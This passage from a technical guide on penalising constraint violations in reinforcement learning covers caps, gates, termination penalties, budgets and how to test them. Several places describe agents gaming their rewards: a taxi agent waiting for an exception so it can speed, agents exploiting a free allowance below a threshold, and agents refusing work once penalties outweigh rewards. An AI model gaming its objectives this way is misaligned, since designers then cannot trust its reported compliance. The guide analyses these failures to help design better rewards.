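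Alcaraz tested the agent as a simulated taxi on a small grid, with rules against speeding, driving on the pavement and stopping on the road. It scored 77 out of a possible 79 without breaking a rule. In a variant of the task, its reward fell early in training because it learned not to pick up a passenger on the road before it learned that it could do so at a parking spot. It later reached the best possible score by waiting until the evening, when an exception allowed it to speed, so ranking the rules first doesn't stop an agent from seeking out exceptions to them.

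Strict ranking works badly when small risks remain. If driving slowly has a one-in-10,000 chance of contact and parking has none, the vehicle stays parked however valuable the trip is. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023), a paper on training legged robots, notes that a limit of zero on the probability of an undesirable event is hard to satisfy when outcomes are random.

Noise in the estimates is also a problem. If two routes are equally safe but earn rewards of 3 and 1, their estimated numbers of violations will almost never match exactly. The vehicle picks the route with the smaller estimate, so it may take the lower-reward route half the time, however small the errors are.

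Alcaraz offers a version with a tolerance, which keeps every action whose expected violations are within a set margin of the lowest. In his example, one action has a reward of 10 with no expected violations, and another has a reward of 15 with 0.2 expected violations. With a margin of 0.3, the agent takes the second. In a test with a margin of one violation, the taxi cut across the pavement for a higher reward. The agent applies the margin afresh at each decision, so ten choices like the one in the example would add two expected violations. The designer also has to choose the margin, which is much the same judgement as choosing a penalty.

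### Taking away part of the future reward

Robotics researchers have a way of limiting penalties that ties the limit to the reward still to come. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, train a four-legged robot to walk over obstacles. When the robot violates a constraint, the program multiplies its current reward and all its later rewards by 1 − δ, as if the episode had ended with probability δ. For each constraint, the program calculates:

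termination probability = p_max × min(1, violation / largest recent violation)

It then sets δ to the highest of these probabilities. The "largest recent violation" is a running average of the worst violation in each batch of experience. Constraints that the robot must never break, such as not hitting its knees or body on anything, have a p_max of 1. For the others, p_max rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training so the robot can explore first.

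With a p_max of 0.25, one step can remove at most a quarter of the robot's remaining reward. Repeated violations compound, so after ten steps at the maximum penalty the robot has about 6% left. Unlike an episode limit, a per-step limit always leaves a penalty for later violations as long as some reward remains.

How well termination deters contact depends on how much reward is left. Suppose the vehicle in the running example makes trips endlessly with a discount factor of 0.99, and each contact has a termination probability of 0.25. Always driving slowly is worth 100, and always driving fast is worth about 20. But on the last trip of an episode, driving fast is worth 3 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.25), or about 2.6, against 1 for driving slowly. Even with a termination probability of 1, driving fast is still worth 1.5. The vehicle can lose only the reward for that trip, which is too little to deter fast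 driving when it leads to contact half the time.

In simulation on flat ground, Chane-Sane and colleagues compared four training runs of each method. A version with only hard constraints and a version that cut off all reward at any violation both received zero reward. Their method averaged a reward of 683 and exceeded its torque limits 0.5% of the time, while a penalty-based method averaged 593 and exceeded them 8% of the time. The two zero scores are good evidence that an unlimited consequence can stop a robot from learning. The comparison with the penalty-based method is harder to interpret, since the two methods differ in more than their limits.

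Using the highest probability instead of the sum keeps more than 60 constraint terms from collectively overwhelming the reward. But it also lets a robot that is already breaking one constraint badly break others less badly without further penalty. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, and warn that constraints with a p_max below 1 are strong preferences, not guarantees. The best policy will usually still violate some constraints where doing so gains more reward than the penalty removes.

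The same paper shows what happens if the reward includes ordinary penalties. Suppose a movement earns 1 for the task and loses 3 for using too much power, for a total of −2. If the movement also breaks a constraint, the total becomes −1.5 when δ is 0.25 and 0 when δ is 1. The robot scores better by breaking the constraint. This is Alcaraz's objection to multiplying negative rewards.

The lunar work solves this by making every term of the reward zero or more. The robot's reward for using little power shrinks exponentially as power use rises, so a violation can only reduce its total reward. This also puts a smooth ceiling on the penalty, because the robot can never lose more than the full reward for low power. But a robot that stands still collects all of that reward, so the reward for the task has to be large enough to make moving worthwhile. In simulated lunar conditions, the trained robot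 violated its softer constraints for as little as a tenth of the time that an unconstrained robot did, and it never violated the hard ones.

Dividing each violation by the largest recent one can weaken a constraint where it matters most. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues, 2026) simulates a spacecraft that has to approach tumbling debris, grip it and stop its rotation. The spacecraft should drift at no more than 0.01 metres per second while gripping, but it exceeds that limit by about 0.09 metres per second during the approach. An excess of 0.01 during the grip is only a ninth of the largest violation, so with a p_max of 0.25 the termination probability is about 0.03.

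Splitting the constraint into a loose one for the whole task and a tight one for contact only raises the probability to about 0.5. Part of the increase comes from raising the tight constraint's p_max to 0.5. With the original p_max, the probability would be about 0.25.

The spacecraft also faced an unavoidable violation. The debris spins faster than the permitted rate until the spacecraft grips it, so a constraint on the debris's spin would have suppressed the reward from the first step of every episode. Applying the constraint only during contact removed the problem. The designers knew in advance when the spacecraft could affect the spin, so they didn't need to estimate whether a violation was avoidable.

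### Limiting only the weight

Methods that adjust the penalty weight λ automatically often cap it, but the cap bounds the penalty only if the violation cost is also bounded. *CAPO* (Dong, Pryzant and colleagues, 2026) uses such a cap in a program that rewrites a language-model agent's instructions without retraining the agent. The program scores each set of instructions by taking its task quality and subtracting, for each cost limit, λ times the excess over that limit. It keeps every λ between 0 and a maximum. If the cost is the share of tasks with a violation, the excess is at most 1, so the deduction is at most the maximum λ. But a cost can also measure something like the length of the instructions, and then the excess can be greater than 1. With a maximum λ of 10, an excess of 5 can lead to a deduction of 50.

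The maximum also has to be high enough. Dong and colleagues' theory assumes it is at least as large as the weight that balances the task against the constraints. In the running example, any maximum below 4 leaves fast driving the better choice. A version of their method met every limit in all six combinations of task area and model that they tested, while each rival met them all in at most one. They don't report how much the maximum contributed to this result.

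Setting the maximum very high weakens the theoretical guarantees. Belouadah and colleagues assume a maximum λ when they prove that their method converges, and doubling that maximum can multiply their bound on the number of updates by up to 128. Their published algorithm has no maximum and only stops λ from falling below zero.

### Choosing a ceiling

A designer can set a ceiling in six steps:

1. Decide whether any reward could justify the violation. If none could, don't use a ceiling.
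2. Charge the decision if there is a reliable estimate of its risk, and otherwise charge each violation.
3. Work out G, R and p, and choose a ceiling between G/p and R/p. For a charge on the decision, p is 1.
4. Subtract the unavoidable part of the violation before applying the ceiling.
5. Calculate the penalties for a mild violation and for the worst likely one. If both reach the ceiling, lower the weight or keep charging at a reduced rate beyond it.
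6. Estimate how often compliant work will incur the penalty by mistake, and check that it still pays.

For contacts in the running example, step 3 gives a range of 4 to 6, so the designer might choose 5. If some trips earn far more reward than others, the largest G may be greater than the smallest R, and no single ceiling will work. The designer then needs a separate ceiling for each kind of trip and has to recalculate these ceilings whenever the rewards change.

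For a violation that no reward could justify, the safest rule is to make the action impossible, because a penalty can only discourage it. The spacecraft could have learned to earn its reward for getting near the debris by grabbing it from a distance and pulling it closer, instead of moving towards it. Its designers made the program hold the arms still until the spacecraft was close, whatever the policy commanded. When they removed this block, the grip became unreliable only if they also removed the penalty for early arm movements, so the penalty alone might have been enough in practice.

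Dong and colleagues likewise say that optimising an agent's instructions does not replace hard safeguards for irreversible or high-stakes actions. If an agent must never delete customer data, the designer should withhold permission to delete it.

Blocking works only if the program can recognise the dangerous action in advance. The program must also leave the agent at least one action, so where every action has a violation cost, as on the icy ramp, it should allow the least harmful one.

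## Testing the penalty and deciding whether a simpler one will do

No published experiment seems to compare a gated and capped penalty directly with an unconditional one, so a designer who wants to know whether the comparator, the gate and the ceiling are worth adding has to run that comparison.

### Where the episodes start

The test needs three groups of starting states, because a penalty can work well in one and fail in another.

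| When the agent could avoid the violation | Example | What a good agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Now | At 20 metres per second, 50 metres from an obstacle | Brakes and stops in time |
| Only by an earlier decision | About to choose a speed, with an obstacle due to appear too close for a fast vehicle to stop | Drives slowly |
| Never | Placed by the simulator 30 metres from an obstacle at 20 metres per second | Brakes fully and hits it at 10 metres per second |

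In the speed example, the episode has to begin before the vehicle chooses its speed, or the test can't measure what the agent has learned about that choice. An agent whose gate measures regret at contact could do well on the other two groups and fail this one.

The designer shouldn't sort the starts with the same estimate that controls the gate, because the test would then repeat the gate's mistakes instead of revealing them. A slow search through many courses of action is a better reference. It may take too much computation to run throughout training, but the test needs only one search per start. The search should use only what the agent could have known at the time.

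Cases that are difficult but avoidable can be hard to find. *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward* (2021) trains other vehicles to crash into the car under test, but penalises them for crashes that are their own fault, such as those caused by swerving into the car's lane without warning. This steers the search towards crashes that a better driving policy would have prevented.

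All three groups are far more dangerous than ordinary driving. The designer should report results for each group separately, then weight them by how often such starts occur in use.

### What to compare

| Training method | What it adds to the comparison |
|---|---|
| No penalty | How strongly the task tempts the agent to commit violations |
| Unconditional penalty, at several weights | The best that the simple method can do |
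| Adaptive multiplier | Whether the algorithm can find the weight without running away |
| Proportional regret | Whether penalising the decision speeds up learning |
| Gate | The effect of waiving penalties |
| Gate with a ceiling | The effect of limiting them |

With accurate estimates, the proportional and unconditional penalties have the same optimal policy, so any difference between them should come from how the agents learn. It is also worth training an agent with an unconditional penalty and the same ceiling, to avoid crediting the gate with an effect of the ceiling.

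Every method needs the same rule for ending episodes. If a collision ends the episode, the agent loses the rest of its reward even when the gate removes the penalty for it. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) presents a driving benchmark with this feature. Its formula gives a score of zero for a collision only if the vehicle was at fault. But any collision ends the episode, and a vehicle that hasn't reached its goal by then also scores zero, whoever was at fault.

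Equal tuning matters as much. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards for simulated driving. The complex one scores the vehicle's speed, position and direction at every step, while the simple one rewards progress along the route and ends the episode after a collision. When each update used 256 samples, the complex reward scored 34 points and the simple one 21. With 1,024 samples, the simple reward scored 38 and the complex one 2, because the agent trained with the complex reward got stuck standing still on many routes. Each figure averages five training runs, yet testing at only one of these sizes would have given a clear but misleading answer.

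A gate also has more settings to adjust. Trying three weights, three thresholds and three ceilings gives 27 combinations, compared with three for an unconditional penalty. Even if every combination were equally good, the best of 27 noisy scores would on average exceed the best of three by more than one standard deviation. Each method should therefore get the same number of tuning runs. The designer can then retrain the chosen version of each from scratch and test it on new starts.

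Computation is harder to equalise because reruns can multiply the number of simulated steps while barely lengthening training, as they did in the rover task of Vaskov and colleagues. Matching training time seems fairest, unless the designer is short of simulator steps.

### What to measure

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Task success | Share of episodes in which the agent completes the task |
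| Total violations | Average violation cost per episode, avoidable or not |
| Excess violations | Total violations minus the lowest average cost achievable from the same starts |
| Unavoidable severity | Average violation cost where no policy could avoid a violation, next to the lowest achievable |
| Refusals | Share of episodes in which the agent declines a task that the reference search can complete at an acceptable risk |
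| False excuses | Share of avoidable violations that the gate treats as unavoidable |
| False blame | Share of unavoidable violations that the gate treats as avoidable |

To compare the error rates of two gates, the designer should apply both to the same recorded violations. Otherwise a gate could look accurate only because its agent gets into easier situations.

Tests should report the share of collisions that are severe as well as the average severity. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained one policy to drive all the vehicles in a simulation, with and without some human driving to imitate. Human data reduced the average change in speed at impact only from 2.10 to 1.78 metres per second, but cut the share of collisions above 15 miles per hour from 23.3% to 2.0%. These figures need some caution, because the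 shares reported for the policy without human data imply an average of at least 2.5 metres per second and so can't describe the same set of collisions as the average of 2.10.

The penalty for a violation should also reflect its severity. If every contact incurs the same penalty, an agent that is certain to hit something has no reason to brake. *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (Porav and Newman, 2019) compares a policy trained with a fixed penalty for any collision with one trained with a penalty based on likely injuries. Both policies did better than braking in a straight line, and the one trained with the injury-based penalty did best.

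### Why excused violations still count

An agent penalised only for excess violations has no incentive to reduce the others. If the definition of "excess" is wrong, a measure that uses the same definition won't reveal the mistake, but total violations can.

Cornelisse and colleagues report both kinds of figure, from 10,000 test scenarios in which the other vehicles follow recorded human trajectories:

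| Training | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Other collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human data | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes of human data | 3.9% | 1.4% | 2.5% |

The human data seem to help if we count only at-fault collisions, and to hurt if we count them all. Some of the extra collisions may be artefacts of the test, since a recorded vehicle can't react and may drive into a slower car from behind. But a car that brakes without good reason would produce the same pattern on a real road. A designer who saw only the at-fault column wouldn't know there was anything to investigate. (With 30 minutes of human data or more, both rates were lower than without any.)

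Fault is also a poor substitute for avoidability. The nuPlan driving benchmark, described in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), treats a vehicle as not at fault if it was hit from behind or was standing still. The CARLA driving simulator counts rear-end collisions against the vehicle that was hit. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate a case in which their vehicle tries to get out of the way of a car running a red light, but accelerates too slowly and is hit from behind. Under nuPlan's rule, their vehicle would not be at fault, although faster acceleration might have prevented the collision. *V-Max* (2025), a framework for training driving agents, sensibly lists all collisions and at-fault collisions as separate measures.

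### How many episodes and training runs

Suppose one policy does harm in 4% of episodes and another in 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the designer needs this many independent episodes for each policy:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two harm rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. The result is 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 episodes. Telling a 3% harm rate from a 2% one takes about 3,820 episodes.

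Testing both policies from the same starts with the same disturbances can reduce the number of starts needed. In the best case, where the safer policy causes harm only when the other one does too, about 390 starts are enough.

These episodes only compare two trained policies. To compare two training methods, the designer also has to repeat the training, because the same method can produce a better or worse policy by chance. If harm rates vary between runs of the same method with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, detecting a difference of 2 points takes about six runs of each method, even if the designer tests each run on thousands of episodes.

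### Tracing faults

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Speed rises before excused contacts | The gate measures regret too late, so the agent profits from entering states with no way out | Restart from several seconds before each contact and search for a way to avoid it |
| The agent suddenly starts refusing tasks | The expected penalty has overtaken the task reward | Calculate the violation rate at which working and refusing score the same, and compare it with the agent's current rate |
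| Many violations have a regret just under the threshold | The agent has learned to use the free allowance | Retrain with half the threshold and see whether the cluster moves with it |
| Results reverse with another comparator | The methods differ in which violations the comparator excuses | Rescore the saved episodes with both comparators and inspect those where they disagree |

The check for refusals adapts a test from *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which calculates how many kilometres a vehicle must average between collisions before a given reward function favours driving over staying parked. In the running example, a slow trip earns 1 and a contact subtracts 10, so driving is better than parking only if fewer than one trip in ten ends in contact. An agent early in training that hits something on every third trip therefore gets more reward by parking, but it then gets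 no practice at driving.

The same paper suggests starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. If the refusals began when a multiplier rose, the designer should also check whether any policy can meet the limit.

### A fixed penalty in Craftax

There is good recent evidence on the simpler method. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, trained agents to play Craftax, a survival game that rewards them for gathering resources, making progress and staying healthy. They added three dilemmas, each with a fixed penalty of 10 for a violation:

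| Dilemma | Violation | How the agent can comply |
|---|---|---|
| No Killing | Killing a harmless creature, such as a cow | Grow plants for food |
| Sustainability | Taking more than 8 units of wood in an episode, counted per extra unit | Stop at 8 |
| Proportional Force | Killing a hostile creature more than 5 tiles away | Let it come closer first |

They also tried three termination rules: ending the episode at the first violation, ending it at the fourth, and never ending it because of violations. For the final test, all agents played without penalties or early endings, and a program counted every violation. If episodes had still ended at the first violation, an agent could never have recorded a second one in the same episode.

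In No Killing, agents without a penalty scored 37.1 and killed a creature in 95% of episodes. Agents with the fixed penalty and no early ending scored 31.8 and killed in about 1% of episodes. Scores for the fixed-penalty agents ranged from 31.5 to 31.9, which suggests that the termination rule made little difference to their scores.

Singh and colleagues also varied the penalty for a violation from 1 to 100. A kill earned the agent about 2.5 points, so a penalty of 1 was too small, and agents still killed in 76% of episodes. The largest penalties lowered the score only to about 31, because an agent that complies is never penalised.

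An adaptive multiplier with a limit of 0.5 kills per episode scored 34.3. Singh and colleagues' own method, which removes the task reward once an episode exceeds a budget of one kill and also subtracts a small penalty for each kill, scored 34.2. They could not tell the methods apart by their averages alone. But the multiplier's agents killed more than once in 1.3% of episodes, compared with 0.4% for the per-episode budget. The penalty of 1 scored slightly higher, at 35.3, but its agents killed more than once in 13.8% of episodes. A test of conditional penalties should likewise report both the average and the worst episodes.

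The other two dilemmas provide less evidence. On Sustainability, the paper reports that agents with the per-episode budget exceeded one violation in 10% of episodes, yet averaged only 1.14 violations in their worst tenth. Both figures can be correct only if the training runs differed widely, and one run did collapse. Proportional Force was hardly a test, because agents without a penalty almost never attacked from a distance.

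The study used three training runs per setting and the same learning settings for every method. It shows that a fixed penalty can work very well where the agent can always comply. But its dilemmas never force the agent to commit a violation, and its penalties don't depend on the alternatives the agent had, so the results don't show what to do on the icy ramp.

### Penalties that start beyond a budget

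Some penalties start only when the violation cost accumulated over an episode, D, exceeds a budget, B. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) describes two versions, both of which let the agent observe its running total.

whole cost: penalty = λD if D > B, and 0 otherwise

excess only: penalty = λ × max(0, D − B)

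With a budget of 25 and a weight of 1, the penalties are:

| Accumulated cost | Whole cost | Excess only |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 26 | 26 | 1 |
| 30 | 30 | 5 |

Under the whole-cost version, the penalty jumps at the boundary because an agent that crosses it is penalised for all the cost it has accumulated. An agent with a total of 24.9 may stop working rather than risk another 0.2. A small error in measuring the cost can also make the difference between no penalty and one of more than 25. Beyond the boundary, both versions add the same penalty for each further unit of cost.

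The jump does have a use, which is to limit how often the agent goes over budget. Let R* be the best return that any policy can achieve if it ignores the budget, and R₀ the best return of a policy that never exceeds it. The optimal policy can't lose more than R* − R₀ in penalties, or it would do better by never exceeding the budget. Every overrun costs at least λB, so:

probability of an overrun ≤ (R* − R₀) / (λB)

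If R* is 30, R₀ is 20 and the budget is 25, a weight of 8 keeps overruns to at most 5% of episodes. However, this argument requires a policy that never exceeds the budget, and no such policy exists if unavoidable costs can exceed it.

The excess-only version has no jump, and it can still make overruns much rarer than a limit on average cost does. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, compared the two kinds of limit in a simulated navigation task with a budget of 25, using five training runs and 1,000 test episodes for each:

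| What the constraint limits | Budget during training | Return | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess over budget | Varied | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Average cost | Varied | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Excess over budget | Fixed | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Average cost | Fixed | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |

Limiting the excess reduced the agent's return very little when the budget varied during training, but by 6.7 points when the budget was fixed. The method also allows a small average excess, so that the multiplier can fall again.

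None of these penalties depends on whether the agent had an alternative. A budget of 25 allows 25 units of violation without penalty, even if the agent could easily have avoided them, and then penalises any further violations, including unavoidable ones. A budget works better for harms that the designer can tolerate in small amounts, such as wear on a machine, than for separating bad luck from bad decisions.

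### When the simpler penalty is better

If the agent can nearly always avoid violations, the lowest achievable cost is close to zero and there are almost no violations to excuse. The designer can check this before building a gate by running the reference search on a sample of realistic starting states. If the unavoidable cost averages 0.001 per episode and the limit is 0.05, unavoidable violations won't make the multiplier grow without bound.

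An unconditional penalty is also better when it is hard to estimate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose 10 of every 100 violations are unavoidable. An unconditional penalty wrongly penalises those 10. A gate that removes the penalty for all 10, but also for a fifth of the avoidable violations, makes 18 mistakes. To make fewer mistakes than the unconditional penalty, this gate must remove the penalty for fewer than one in nine avoidable violations. It probably needs to be more accurate than that, because a penalty for an unavoidable violation often cancels out when the agent's possible actions are compared, whereas wrongly removing a penalty teaches the agent that it can commit a violation without being penalised.

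The third reason is that a pedestrian's injuries are the same whether or not the vehicle could have stopped. If the agent decides how often or where to drive, it should take all the expected injuries into account, including those that would happen even if it drove perfectly. Lawyers make a similar distinction between strict liability, where someone who causes harm pays regardless of fault, and negligence, where they pay only if they were careless. A driver who is liable only for carelessness has little reason to make fewer trips.

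A simple penalty also worked well in one driving study. Jaeger and colleagues give the agent up to 100 points for completing a route, and any collision deducts 1 point and ends the episode. They keep the deduction small so that an untrained agent still has a reason to start driving. After training on 300 million samples, their agent scored 64, compared with 22 for the best earlier reinforcement-learning method they tested. Much of that gain came from the larger scale of training, and they didn't test a conditional penalty.

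A conditional penalty is more likely to be worth using if the environment often puts the agent in danger through no choice of its own, if refusing work has serious drawbacks, and if a simulator can replay the same situation with another action. The case is stronger when the mix of situations keeps changing, because someone would otherwise have to keep adjusting the limit by hand. Even then, a designer whose only problem is a multiplier that keeps growing can apply the limit to regret and leave the penalty unchanged. A gate is worth adding only if it improves task success without raising total violations, or reduces total violations without lowering task success, and the improvement is larger than the variation between training runs.

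### Whether an auditor can check it

An auditor can recompute an unconditional penalty from the recorded violation and the weight. To check a conditional one, the auditor also needs the comparator, the threshold, the disturbances and the version of the simulator or safety value that the program used. If the safety value changes during training, the same action in the same state may bring a penalty at one time but not at another. A company could also choose a weak comparator to make its agent's record look better.

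A record of unconditional penalties doesn't show whether the agent could have done anything else, which is often what an investigator most wants to know. To use a conditional penalty, the designer has to state what the agent should have done instead, and others can challenge that.

Written rules make the decision easier to check but less accurate. Under the nuPlan criteria listed in *V-Max*, hitting a stopped vehicle is always the agent's fault, and a vehicle that has stopped is never at fault. Anyone can apply these rules to a recording, but a vehicle that had stopped for no reason in the fast lane of a motorway would not be at fault under them. Li and Shi's rules for language-model agents involve the same trade-off.

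A designer can get much of the benefit of a conditional penalty by training with an unconditional one and recording each violation's estimated regret separately. An investigator can then see which violations seem to have been avoidable, and errors in the estimate can't affect what the agent learns.
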